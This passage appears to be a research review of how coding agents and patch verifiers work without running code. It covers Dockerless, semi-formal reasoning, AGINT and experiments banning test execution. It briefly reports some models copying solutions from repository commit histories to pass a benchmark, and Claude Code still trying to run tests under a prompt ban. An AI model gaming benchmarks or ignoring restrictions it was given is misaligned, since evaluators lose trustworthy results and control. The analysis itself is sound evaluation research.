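| The same, then RL with DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| The same, then RL with Dockerless | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| The same, then RL with real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Dockerless came within 0.4 points of real tests on Verified, 1.3 on Multilingual and 0.5 on Pro. The paper presents this as matching ordinary training. However, all three reinforcement learning runs started from the model in the fifth row, and even training with real tests improved it by only 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 points. Training that produced no improvement would therefore have come within two points of real tests on Verified and half a point on Pro.

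Training with Dockerless produced about three quarters of the gain from training with tests on Verified and nearly two thirds on Multilingual. On Pro, the score with Dockerless slipped from 35.3% to 35.2%. On Verified, the agent solved seven more issues after training with Dockerless and nine more after training with tests, and the paper reports one training run for each reward. Dockerless looks like a usable reward, but 50 training steps on an agent that had little left to gain can't show that it is as good as running the tests.

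In the run with real tests, the agent also worked in complete environments during training, while the agent rewarded by Dockerless worked in the plain image, so this comparison measures the combined effect of removing the environment and replacing the reward. The run with DeepSWE's verifier is a cleaner comparison because only the reward changed. It finished 1.1 to 2.7 points below Dockerless and did not improve on the starting model anywhere.

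Dockerless did better as a filter for examples to imitate. Training on the attempts it chose worked better than training on random ones, by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all three benchmarks, and about as well as training on attempts made in complete environments. Filtering is the easier job, since a filter can discard three quarters of the attempts and only the top-ranked ones need to be good.

Results for individual languages suggest where the missing environment hurts. After the imitation stage, the agent trained on attempts from full environments was 7.0 points better on Rust and 13.3 points better on C. Compilers for these languages report type errors and missing references before a program can run, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that the agent needs those reports. The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The other agent was ahead by 13.3 points on TypeScript and 8.3 on C++,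 and Zeng and colleagues set those results aside because they come from only 30 and 12 issues.

Dockerless saves the work of setting up each repository, but it takes longer to compute the reward than running the tests does. An attempt took 2,308 seconds on average, and computing its reward added between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the method. Dockerless was the slowest, at 7.2% of the total time per attempt. It could probably be faster if it used one search for all eight attempts at an issue, since the questions and answers don't depend on the candidate patch. The researchers ran a new search for every score.

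### What Dockerless replaces

The paper calls this training "environment-free", meaning only that nobody had to set up each repository. The agent could still run commands in the plain image and read their output.

The verifier still depends on execution labels, but only for its own training. Those labels came from one set of issues, and the agent then trained on another. Someone who has trained the verifier once can use it on new repositories without running their tests. This reduces the need for tests more than Zhu and colleagues demonstrated with CodeScaler, where most of the gain came from problems that already had tests.

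The reference patch is a stricter requirement. Code bases without a working environment usually have a history of fixed bugs, and each fix can serve as a reference, so Dockerless can help train an agent on them. But a new bug has no correct fix yet, so Dockerless can't choose among several patches for it or assess whether an agent's patch is safe to merge. SWE-RM can judge such patches, although it needs a record of the agent's work.

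A reference patch could also make the verifier too strict towards unusual solutions. The matplotlib candidate used the same logic as the reference in a different form, but a patch that fixes the bug in another file or by another method would be harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues report no error rates for such patches. If the verifier scores them too low, an agent trained on its rewards would learn to make only the fixes that developers usually make.

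### Writing out the argument

Dockerless gives its final judgment as a single token, with no written reasoning about what the candidate patch does. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) at Meta instead left the model's weights unchanged and wrote a prompt that requires the model to justify its verdict step by step. They call this semi-formal reasoning because it is structured like a proof but written in ordinary language.

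The main task is to judge whether two patches are equivalent, meaning that the repository's test suite gives the same pass or fail results for both. If one is a reference patch, which passes all its tests, judging equivalence is the same as judging whether the other patch is correct.

The model can search the repository with shell commands for up to 100 steps, but it can't run the repository's code or tests. It can run small scripts of its own to check how Python behaves, so a little execution remains. Before giving a verdict, it has to fill in a template:

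- what each patch changes, and what the tests check;
- for each test, whether it passes with the first patch and with the second, and the path through the code that leads to this result;
- a test that separates the two patches, or the reason why no such test exists;
- the conclusion that follows.

One example comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The issue concerned two-digit years for dates before the year 1000, and two agents proposed these fixes, shown here in simplified form:

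```python
# Patch 1
padded = format(year, "04d")
return padded[-2:]

# Patch 2
remainder = year % 100
return "%02d" % remainder
```

For the year 476, Patch 1 seems to pad the number to "0476" and keep the last two characters, "76". Patch 2 takes the remainder after dividing by 100, which is also 76. With an ordinary prompt, the model concluded that the patches were equivalent.

Patch 1 crashes because the file it changes defines its own `format` function, which Python uses instead of the built-in one. Django's version expects a date, so it fails when it receives the number 476 and looks for the day. The template required the model to trace what happens in each test, so the model looked up `format`, found the definition on line 340 and gave the right verdict.

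The search in Dockerless could easily miss this kind of mistake, because the problem lies in a function that the candidate calls, and the sub-agents have no information about what the candidate calls.

Ugare and Chandra tested the template on 170 difficult pairs of patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge:

| Prompt | All pairs | Equivalent pairs | Different pairs | Average steps |
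|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2% | 78.0% | 78.6% | 10 |
| Semi-formal | 88.8% | 93.0% | 82.9% | 28 |

The percentages imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were different, so the template corrected a net 15 verdicts on equivalent pairs but only three on different ones. It mostly kept the model from being misled by differences that didn't matter, whereas in the Django example it helped the model find one that did. Even with the template, the model called 12 of the 70 different pairs equivalent. In training, this kind of mistake would reward a broken patch.

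In a second test, the judge compared 200 patches by a coding agent with the reference patches. Half of the agent's patches were correct. The table gives the share of right verdicts from Opus 4.5 and the smaller Sonnet 4.5:

| What the judge did | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Searched the repository, ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
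| Searched the repository, semi-formal prompt | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Searching the repository was no better for Opus than reading the changed files, and nearly all of the improvement came with the template. This is consistent with Dockerless, where searching had a small effect. A model apparently gains little from access to more code unless something makes it trace the code through to a result.

Ugare and Chandra write that 93% approaches the reliability needed for a training reward, but they didn't use their judge to train an agent. Their judge also had more help than Dockerless, because it read the code of the tests that decide whether a patch is correct, as well as the reference patch. It was therefore predicting the results of known tests. This could replace execution where tests exist without an environment to run them, but it wouldn't help with code that has no tests.

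Most of the errors that remained with the template had one of three causes. The model assumed what a function does without following the call, guessed how outside libraries behave from their function names because their source code wasn't available, or found a real difference between the patches but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests.

A long argument can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In another of the paper's tasks, the model had to say whether a program needed a check for an empty setting. It traced five functions, found a case in which the setting could be empty, and answered that the check was necessary, but it missed that later code already handled the problem. The template also didn't help every model on every task. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from it on questions about code, and did slightly worse with it at locating the lines that cause a failing test.

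### Checking the argument

Nothing in the template checks whether the model's statements are true. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, had earlier tried to check a model's reasoning automatically. A second model translated the first one's explanation into formal statements, and a logic program tested whether those statements supported the conclusion. On 20 questions about whether two pieces of code were equivalent, the first model got eight wrong, and the check caught six of those errors.

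The check tests only whether the conclusion follows from the model's claims. Sistla and colleagues left checking those claims against the code to later work, so an explanation that mistook Django's `format` for the built-in function could still pass.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AGINT, in which the model does not decide when to stop. The model files its findings as separate records, and a program accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules. The program also grades the evidence. A finding with no source gets a low grade, one that cites an existing line of a file gets a higher grade, and only one backed by a run that the program itself carries out gets the highest.

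The model can propose a verdict at any time, but the program blocks it until the records meet certain conditions. To accept a patch, the model must have recorded a cited analysis and a predicted pass for every test it examined. It must then re-examine its least certain prediction and account for the tests it didn't trace. Rejecting a patch requires less, because one predicted failure is enough.

He and colleagues tested AGINT on patches whose authors were other coding agents. The judge saw the code of the tests but no reference patch, and ran nothing. One set of patches came from SWE-bench-Live and the other from DeepSWE, a benchmark that has nothing to do with Together AI's agent of the same name. The researchers also tested an agent with an ordinary prompt and one with the semi-formal template. Half of the patches in each set were correct, and the table gives the share of right verdicts:

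| Judge | SWE-bench-Live | DeepSWE benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, ordinary prompt | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| Opus 4.8, semi-formal template | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| Opus 4.8, AGINT | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5, ordinary prompt | 54.7% | 48.5% |
| GLM-5, semi-formal template | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5, AGINT | 63.0% | 50.7% |

The semi-formal template reached only about 69% here, with a newer version of Opus, compared with 93% when it had a reference patch. The missing reference probably explains much of the drop, but the patches were also harder to judge. The SWE-bench-Live set consists mainly of issues that some agents had solved and others had not, and the DeepSWE set pairs a correct and an incorrect attempt by the same agent. Both benchmarks are also more recent than SWE-bench, whose issues and fixes a model may have seen during training.

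AGINT helped GLM-5 on SWE-bench-Live because GLM-5 had been accepting almost every patch. With the fixed rules, it rejected nearly three times as large a share of the incorrect patches, but also a few more correct ones. On the DeepSWE patches, GLM-5 did no better than guessing with any of the methods. For Opus 4.8, the differences are small enough that He and colleagues claim no effect, and they ran each of the two comparison methods only once.

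The paper states clearly that the program can check that a cited line exists, but not that the model's description of it is accurate. A model could cite the call to `format` in the Django patch, wrongly describe it as Python's built-in function, and still pass the check.

*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, a system that also needs no reference patch. A model reads the candidate patch and the agent's record with the issue removed, works out which problem the patch appears to solve, and then compares this with the actual issue. Removing the issue is meant to keep its wording from influencing how the model reads the patch. The method should be good at catching a patch that solves the wrong problem, but it seems less suited to one that attempts the right problem and crashes, as the first Django patch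 does.

He and colleagues also tested AGINT with code execution allowed. They took 142 small Java programs with known faults, along with a repaired version of each, and asked GLM-5 for an input that would trigger the fault. AGINT reported a fault only if its fixed program had run the input and detected the failure. It confirmed the fault in all 142 faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones. GLM-5 had proposed inputs for 138 of the repaired programs too, and AGINT had to run them to establish that none triggered the fault.

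## What happens when working agents may not run code

Dockerless and AGINT judge finished patches, but the agents that write the patches usually still run code while they work. One measure of how much an agent needs to run code is its execution dependence, which is its pass rate with execution allowed minus its pass rate on the same problems with execution withdrawn. Withdrawing execution removes only the feedback during the task.

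### How often agents run tests

Lin and colleagues first analyzed 7,745 public records of four agents working on SWE-bench issues with twelve models. Every combination of agent and model ran tests, on average 8.8 times per issue. OpenHands, an open-source agent, ran tests 18.7 times per issue with Claude Sonnet 4, while the simpler Mini-SWE-agent ran them 2.0 times with GPT-5.2. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex still ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps.

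Test runs were more likely to pass late in an attempt. For OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% passed in the first third of the conversation and 72% in the last third. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents understand the bug better by then and choose better tests. A simpler explanation is that the patch is in place by then, and a test that reproduces the bug should fail until it is fixed.

How often agents run their tests doesn't show whether running them helps, because agents may test more when they are stuck. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, found that agents ran their newly written tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 times on issues they solved. Measuring the effect of execution requires having the same agent attempt the same issues with and without it.

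### Five levels of access

Lin and colleagues tested three agents on 200 issues, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source agent OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted each issue once under each of five conditions, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

Under the ban, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the researchers did not install the project's dependencies. The agent could still search and edit files and use Python for simple commands. Two other conditions set a budget of one or three points, with a test run costing one point and a script 0.3. A fourth condition allowed any run but asked the agent to mind the cost, and the last had no limits. The resolve rates, in percent, were:

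| Agent and issues | Ban | Budget of 1 | Budget of 3 | Cost-aware | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For the two commercial agents, the ban lowered the resolve rate by 1.25 points on average compared with no limits. For OpenCode, the differences canceled out.

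The budget conditions reveal little about how much a little execution helps, because two of the agents ignored the budgets. With a budget of one point, Claude Code attempted more than six test runs per issue. OpenCode attempted 12.9 on Lite, compared with 10.7 when it had no limits. Lin and colleagues credit its good results in this condition to "a single well-chosen execution", but their own counts rule that out. The change was that OpenCode submitted a patch for 74 of the 100 Lite issues, compared with 50 when it had no limits.

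### Not significantly different, and not shown to be equal

None of the six differences between the ban and no limits is statistically significant. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two conditions on the same issues, using only those an agent solved in one condition but not the other. Claude Code solved 6 Verified issues only under the ban and 9 only without it. If execution made no difference, each of these 15 issues would be equally likely to fall on either side. Fifteen coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 6 about 61% of the time (p = 0.607), so the result is no evidence of an effect.

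But it isn't evidence of equality either. With 15 such issues, only a split of at least 12 to 3 would have been significant, which means a loss of 9 points. For Codex on Verified, only four issues changed, and even a 4 to 0 split would have given p = 0.125.

Showing that two conditions are practically equal takes an equivalence test. The researchers choose a margin, here 5 points, and test two possibilities separately: that the ban costs at least 5 points, and that it gains at least 5. If the data reject both, the true difference is smaller than the margin. This procedure, called TOST (two one-sided tests), amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. If an agent solves $b$ of $n$ issues only under the ban and $c$ only without it, the usual formula for the interval is

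$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

Applied to the published counts, it gives these intervals for the loss caused by the ban, in points:

| Agent and issues | Solved only under the ban | Solved only with no limits | McNemar p | 90% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 5 | 6 | 1.000 | −4.5 to 6.5 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 6 | 9 | 0.607 | −3.4 to 9.4 |
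| Codex, Lite | 4 | 3 | 1.000 | −5.3 to 3.3 |
| Codex, Verified | 1 | 3 | 0.625 | −1.3 to 5.3 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 4 | 3 | 1.000 | −5.3 to 3.3 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 4 | 5 | 1.000 | −3.9 to 5.9 |

Lin and colleagues report that only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, met the criterion, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.8. Even that result depends on how the interval is calculated, since the usual formula gives one that narrowly fails the criterion. They still describe the other results as within the margin, which is true of the measured differences but not of their intervals.

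Pooling the four comparisons of commercial agents strengthens the case for equivalence. The loss is then 1.25 points, with an interval of about −1 to 4, which is inside the margin. But pooling treats the 400 results as independent even though both agents worked on the same issues, and it could hide a larger loss for Claude Code. The margin is also generous, since Shum and colleagues counted a gain of 3 points as an improvement when they added SWE-RM's score to the test reward.

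### Whether the agents obeyed the ban

Under the ban, Codex almost never tried to run tests, while Claude Code tried about 0.8 times per issue. Lin and colleagues' table shows that at least 70% of such attempts reached the test stage and nearly half returned a usable pass or fail, although they write that the attempts failed because the dependencies were missing. Claude Code still got far less feedback than it did with no limits, when it got about five usable results per issue.

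Two stricter comparisons gave a slightly larger loss. On the 84 Verified issues where Claude Code made no attempt to run tests under the ban, it solved 61.9%, compared with 66.7% of the same issues with no limits. When the researchers repeated the Verified experiment with the test commands blocked in the tool itself, Claude Code solved 63%, compared with 67% with no limits. So disobeying the ban doesn't explain why the loss was small. All three estimates for Claude Code on Verified (3, 4.8 and 4 points) point to some loss, but they aren't independent because they share the same unrestricted run.

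### What the ban saved

The ban reduced Claude Code's token use by 56% on Lite and 62% on Verified, and its running time by 48% and 54%. Codex used 13.5% fewer tokens on Lite and about 1% fewer on Verified, where it took as long as before. It had been running only about three tests per issue and used most of its tokens on other things. For Codex, the main benefit would be not having to build and maintain the repository's environment.

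Some test runs are wasted. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* that agents repeated identical tests without changing the patch in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. In one Django task, Claude Code ran the same test eight times and kept getting the same module error. But these repeats made up at most 5.4% of the cost of a task, so cutting them would save far less than the ban saved for Claude Code.

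### Single edits and weak tests

Lin and colleagues give two main reasons why execution made so little difference. The first is that agents could find the faulty code by reading. On the issues that Claude Code solved in both conditions, it edited at least one of the right files 97% of the time with execution and 98% without. The second is that the commercial agents made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts, which left little for feedback to correct.

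The second reason is that the agents' own tests poorly predicted the results of the hidden tests. Among the issues that the commercial agents failed in both conditions, Claude Code's own tests had passed at least once in 81% of cases, and Codex's in all cases. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper's tables give different failure counts (58 and 84 for Claude Code).

These percentages are also weaker evidence against the agents' tests than they seem, because an agent that stops once its tests pass will have passing tests for most of its failures, even if the tests are good. A fairer measure is how often a patch is right when the agent's tests pass. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests for the new feature. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had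 agents write test suites from specifications, then ran the suites on programs that each violated one requirement. The strongest agent's suites caught just over half of these programs.

Better tests seem to help more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of change requests, either with or without the human-written tests for earlier requests in the repository. Seeing those tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 points. The agents could read the tests as well as run them, so the gain may not come from execution alone.

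Execution may also be more useful than Lin and colleagues' unrestricted condition shows. About a third of Codex's test runs after its first edit failed because of environment errors, as did 15% to 18% of Claude Code's. A developer with a working test setup would get more from each run.

### Memorized fixes and easy bugs

The agents might also have managed without running code because they had seen SWE-bench's public fixes in training. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) lists memorization of benchmarks as a known distortion of reported scores, along with infrastructure noise, saturation and variation between runs.

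Lin and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing the patches an agent wrote with and without execution. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex. They conclude that the models were not reproducing memorized patches word for word. But a model that remembers which function was wrong, and why, could write the fix differently each time. Comparing the patches with the official fixes would have been more informative.

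They also argue that the model in OpenCode finished training before SWE-bench Verified came out, yet solved no fewer issues on average under the ban. This doesn't settle the matter either, because Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, whose issues and fixes were already public. OpenCode also solved only 6% to 14% of issues with or without execution, so its solve rate could not have fallen far.

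The ban may also have had little effect because many of the bugs were easy. The official fix changed the code in only one place for 62 of the 100 Verified issues. If execution matters more for complicated bugs, the ban should reduce the share of issues resolved more among the other 38. But on the 13 issues whose fixes changed at least four places, Claude Code resolved more under the ban (46.2%) than with no limits (23.1%). Lin and colleagues say this refutes the idea, but the difference is three issues. They also took the first 100 issues from each benchmark instead of a random sample, so the mix of projects and bugs may not be typical of the full sets.

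### Removing the environment

Zeng and colleagues found a larger loss in a similar experiment. Before training anything with Dockerless, they tested whether agents could do useful work in the plain Ubuntu image. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 in OpenHands, first in each repository's own container and then in the plain image. Across SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, the resolve rate fell by 7.1 points on average and by as much as 13.9. GPT-5.4 lost 3.0 to 4.0 points on each benchmark, so the other three models must have lost a little over 8 on average.

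This is more than Zeng and colleagues' whole training method later added on Verified (2.4 points) or Pro (2.9 points), though they describe it as "only a few points".

Agents could run much the same things in both experiments. Sun and colleagues distinguish four layers of an agent's environment: the files, a terminal, a sandbox that combines them, and a full container with the project's dependencies. In a sandbox, an agent can search and edit any repository but usually can't run the repository's programs. Both experiments removed the full container and left roughly a sandbox. Lin and colleagues also told the agents not to run tests, while Zeng and colleagues let them issue any command.

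The looser restriction went with the larger loss, so the strictness of the ban can't explain the difference. The instruction may even have helped, though neither team tested this. An agent that knows it can't run the tests can plan around that instead of risking wasted steps on commands that fail.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't seem to explain the larger loss. Multilingual does include languages whose compilers give an agent useful error reports, but when Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, it lost 9.4 points on Verified and only 3.0 on Multilingual.

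The models are a more likely cause. OpenAI's models lost little performance in both experiments. In the public records, GPT-5 ran tests 4.1 times per issue in OpenHands, while an earlier Kimi model ran them 15.5 times. Models that test more may lose more when they can't run tests, although two model families are too few to establish this.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. The interval for Claude Code on Verified extends to a loss of 9.4 points, which includes the 7.1-point average, so the small loss in the first experiment could be partly due to chance.

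### Asking agents to write more tests or fewer

Chen, Peng and colleagues changed only whether agents wrote new test files. They started from public runs of Mini-SWE-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, in which writing such files had little to do with whether agents resolved an issue. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the issues and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

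They then asked two models that wrote fewer tests to create at least one test file per issue, and two that wrote many to create none. The "complied" column gives the share of issues on which the agent switched from writing no test file to writing one, or the reverse:

| Model | Request | Complied | Solved before | Solved after | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
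| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | no new test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | no new test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the four differences is significant. Chen, Peng and colleagues interpret this more cautiously than Lin and colleagues do, and state that the results don't establish equal effectiveness. For Kimi, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2.

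GPT-5.2's total did not change, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. Some of these changes would happen if the agent tried the same issues again with the same prompt, but the study has no repeated runs to show how many.

DeepSeek's total may hide a real loss. On the 373 issues where it stopped writing test files as asked, it lost 49 and gained 28, a net loss of 21. Gains on other issues offset more than half of that. This is only weak evidence, though, because an attempt that ends early would also contain no test file.

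The agents in the experiment could still run the repository's existing tests and short snippets of code, so execution was not banned. They used the test files they wrote mainly to see what the program did, which they could also do with a snippet, rather than to check that it was correct. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements per issue that printed a value and five that checked one.

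*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that comparing runs with and without tests can't separate whether relevant tests were available from whether they were valid or whether the model used them. In one experiment it describes, Qwen3.6-27B always followed a rule stated in words but adapted to a rule conveyed through tests only 60.6% of the time. An agent may therefore gain little from tests because it uses them poorly.

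### Newer models and longer tasks

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are no longer the strongest models, and SWE-bench Verified is now too easy to reveal much about their successors. In *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) list resolve rates of 96% to 97% for the best of these. They also tested newer models on longer tasks, with and without execution feedback.

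Their system, HERMES, gives each relevant file in a repository its own language model. These models edit their files and send one another messages. HERMES then runs the repository, and a diagnosis model traces any failure to the files that need changing, for up to three rounds of revision. The scores with and without execution feedback, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol, with | GPT-5.6 Sol, without | Claude Sonnet 5, with | Claude Sonnet 5, without |
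|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 97.0 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 81.8 |
| SWE Refactor Bench | 31.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 14.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8 | 43.6 | 35.8 | 28.8 |
| DevOps-Gym | 55.4 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 43.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost about as much on Verified as Claude Code did, but its number of unsolved issues more than doubled, from 15 to 31. On SWE Refactor Bench, where the agent has to move a whole repository to a different set of technologies, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nearly a third of its score. Such a large change has many parts that must work together, and running the program is a direct way to find those that don't.

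Jin and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6 Sol with execution but no revision. It scored 92.2% on Verified and 18.5% on SWE Refactor Bench, slightly below the version without execution feedback. Revising without test results therefore seems to give only a quarter to a third of the benefit of revising with them.

These losses may be larger than an ordinary agent's, because HERMES relies on failures to decide which files to revise. SWE Refactor Bench has only 20 tasks, but three runs of the full system on it gave 31.0 with a spread of 1.3 points, so a loss of 9.5 is unlikely to be noise.

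Outside ordinary programming, agents can depend on execution even more. *SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on ten tasks in Simulink, a tool for building engineering models from diagrams. The agent did much worse when it could build and compile its models but not simulate them. The researchers had picked tasks on which it did well with all its tools, so some decline was likely anyway.

The largest drop in performance was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, and with all their tools they solved between 36 and 45 of 72 problems. Without the two tools that gave them feedback from Lean, GPT-5.6 Sol solved four and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved one. Removing only the interactive Lean session made little difference, since the agents could still build the file and read the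 errors. Lean accepts a proof only if every line is correct, whereas most of the bug fixes in the first experiment changed the code in one place.

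## How to measure whether a model depends less on execution

Lin and colleagues measured how much existing agents lose when they can't run code. To show that a training method reduces this loss, researchers have to measure it before and after training. The appendix to the Dockerless paper comes closest to this comparison.

### Four pass rates

The design takes one model before and after training, and tests each version with execution allowed and with execution withdrawn. If $P$ is the pass rate, then execution dependence $D$ and its change are

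$$D = P_{\text{allowed}} - P_{\text{withdrawn}}, \qquad \Delta D = D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}$$

A negative $\Delta D$ means that the model depends less on execution, but that isn't always good news. These invented results show why:

| Model | Allowed | Withdrawn | Dependence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 50% | 10 | – |
| After training A | 61% | 57% | 4 | −6 |
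| After training B | 52% | 50% | 2 | −8 |
| After training C | 68% | 58% | 10 | 0 |

Training A achieves what a replacement for execution should. Training B leaves the lowest dependence, but only because the model got worse at using test results. Training C improves the model's scores both with and without execution, but doesn't change its dependence. A successful method should therefore raise the score without execution, while lowering the score with execution by no more than a margin the researchers chose beforehand.

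All four runs need the same problems, hidden tests and token limit. The limit matters because running tests uses tokens. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code used about 63,000 tokens per SWE-bench Verified issue under the ban and 167,000 with unrestricted execution. With the tokens from one unrestricted attempt, it could have made two attempts under the ban and let a verifier choose between them.

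The model should also have the same files in both conditions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If only the full container includes that history, some of the measured dependence on execution will come from access to the solutions.

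Researchers should also say exactly what they withdrew. Zeng and colleagues, for example, withdrew the repository's environment but not all execution.

### Counting test runs

A simpler measure would be how often the model runs tests, but this says little about how much it needs them. These are the figures for Lin and colleagues' three agents on SWE-bench Verified with no limits, next to the loss under the ban:

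| Agent | Test runs attempted per issue | Runs with a usable result | Points lost under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Codex | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2 |
| OpenCode | 11.5 | 3.0 | 1 |

OpenCode attempted the most test runs, and its performance fell the least without execution, although the drops are too uncertain to rank the agents. Many of its runs gave no clear pass or fail, and even a usable result may only confirm a patch that was already right. Across both benchmarks, 547 of the 600 agent-issue pairs had the same outcome with and without execution.

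A low count of test runs can be equally misleading, because a single run may reveal the one error that matters. Penalizing every test run during training would also lower the count, whether or not the model had learned to reason about programs. Counts are still useful for checking whether an agent obeyed a ban on running tests.

### Dockerless before and after training

Zeng and colleagues tested their 9-billion-parameter model and several trained versions both in full environments and in the plain image. Subtracting the second score from the first gives each version's dependence on the environment, in points:

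| Training | Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Imitation of attempts made in full environments | 10.0 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Imitation of attempts chosen by Dockerless | 8.6 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with Dockerless | 8.2 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

The paper concludes that the models trained with Dockerless are more robust without an environment, because they lost 7.1 and 6.8 points while the model trained on attempts from full environments lost 9.4. This is a fair comparison of two kinds of training, but it omits the untrained model, which lost only 6.2 points. Training with Dockerless therefore avoided most of the increase in average dependence that came with the other kind of training, but did not reduce dependence below that of the untrained model.

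Training the model to imitate attempts from full environments raised its average score by 3.0 points when it had an environment and lowered it by 0.2 points when it didn't. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and use, which is plausible, since the model had learned from examples in which the tests worked.

The final Dockerless model's average rose from 44.4% to 49.1% with environments and from 38.2% to 42.2% without them. Its score without environments was 86% of its score with them, the same share as for the untrained model. This resembles training C more than training A.

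The averages combine a fall in dependence of 1.2 points on Verified and 1.7 on Pro, where both scores rose, with an increase of 4.7 on Multilingual. All of these changes could be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues from three models in two agent programs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable. A change in dependence is calculated from four scores, so if their errors are independent and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the change has a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

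The appendix also omits the agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with real test results as the reward. That agent's score without an environment would help show whether replacing test results in the reward affects how much a model depends on execution.

### How much of execution's gain a substitute recovers

A related question is how much of the benefit of execution a substitute can provide. It takes three pass rates to answer, one without feedback, one with the substitute and one with real execution:

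$$S = \frac{P_{\text{substitute}} - P_{\text{none}}}{P_{\text{execution}} - P_{\text{none}}}$$

On the DMC problems, real execution raised CWM's pass rate by 4.5 points, from 60.8% to 65.3%. Self-RLEF's simulated feedback recovered 2.4 of those points, or 53%. The same calculation works for rewards. On Verified, real tests added 1.8 points, and reinforcement learning with Dockerless recovered 1.4 of them, or 78%. On Pro, where real tests added 0.4 points, it recovered none.

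The 78% is higher than the 53%, but it represents only seven issues out of nine. The share would be 100% if the tests had added seven issues and 64% if they had added eleven. On Pro, the tests added only about three issues, so a single issue changes the share by about a third. When the denominator is this small, it's better to report the three scores without the share.

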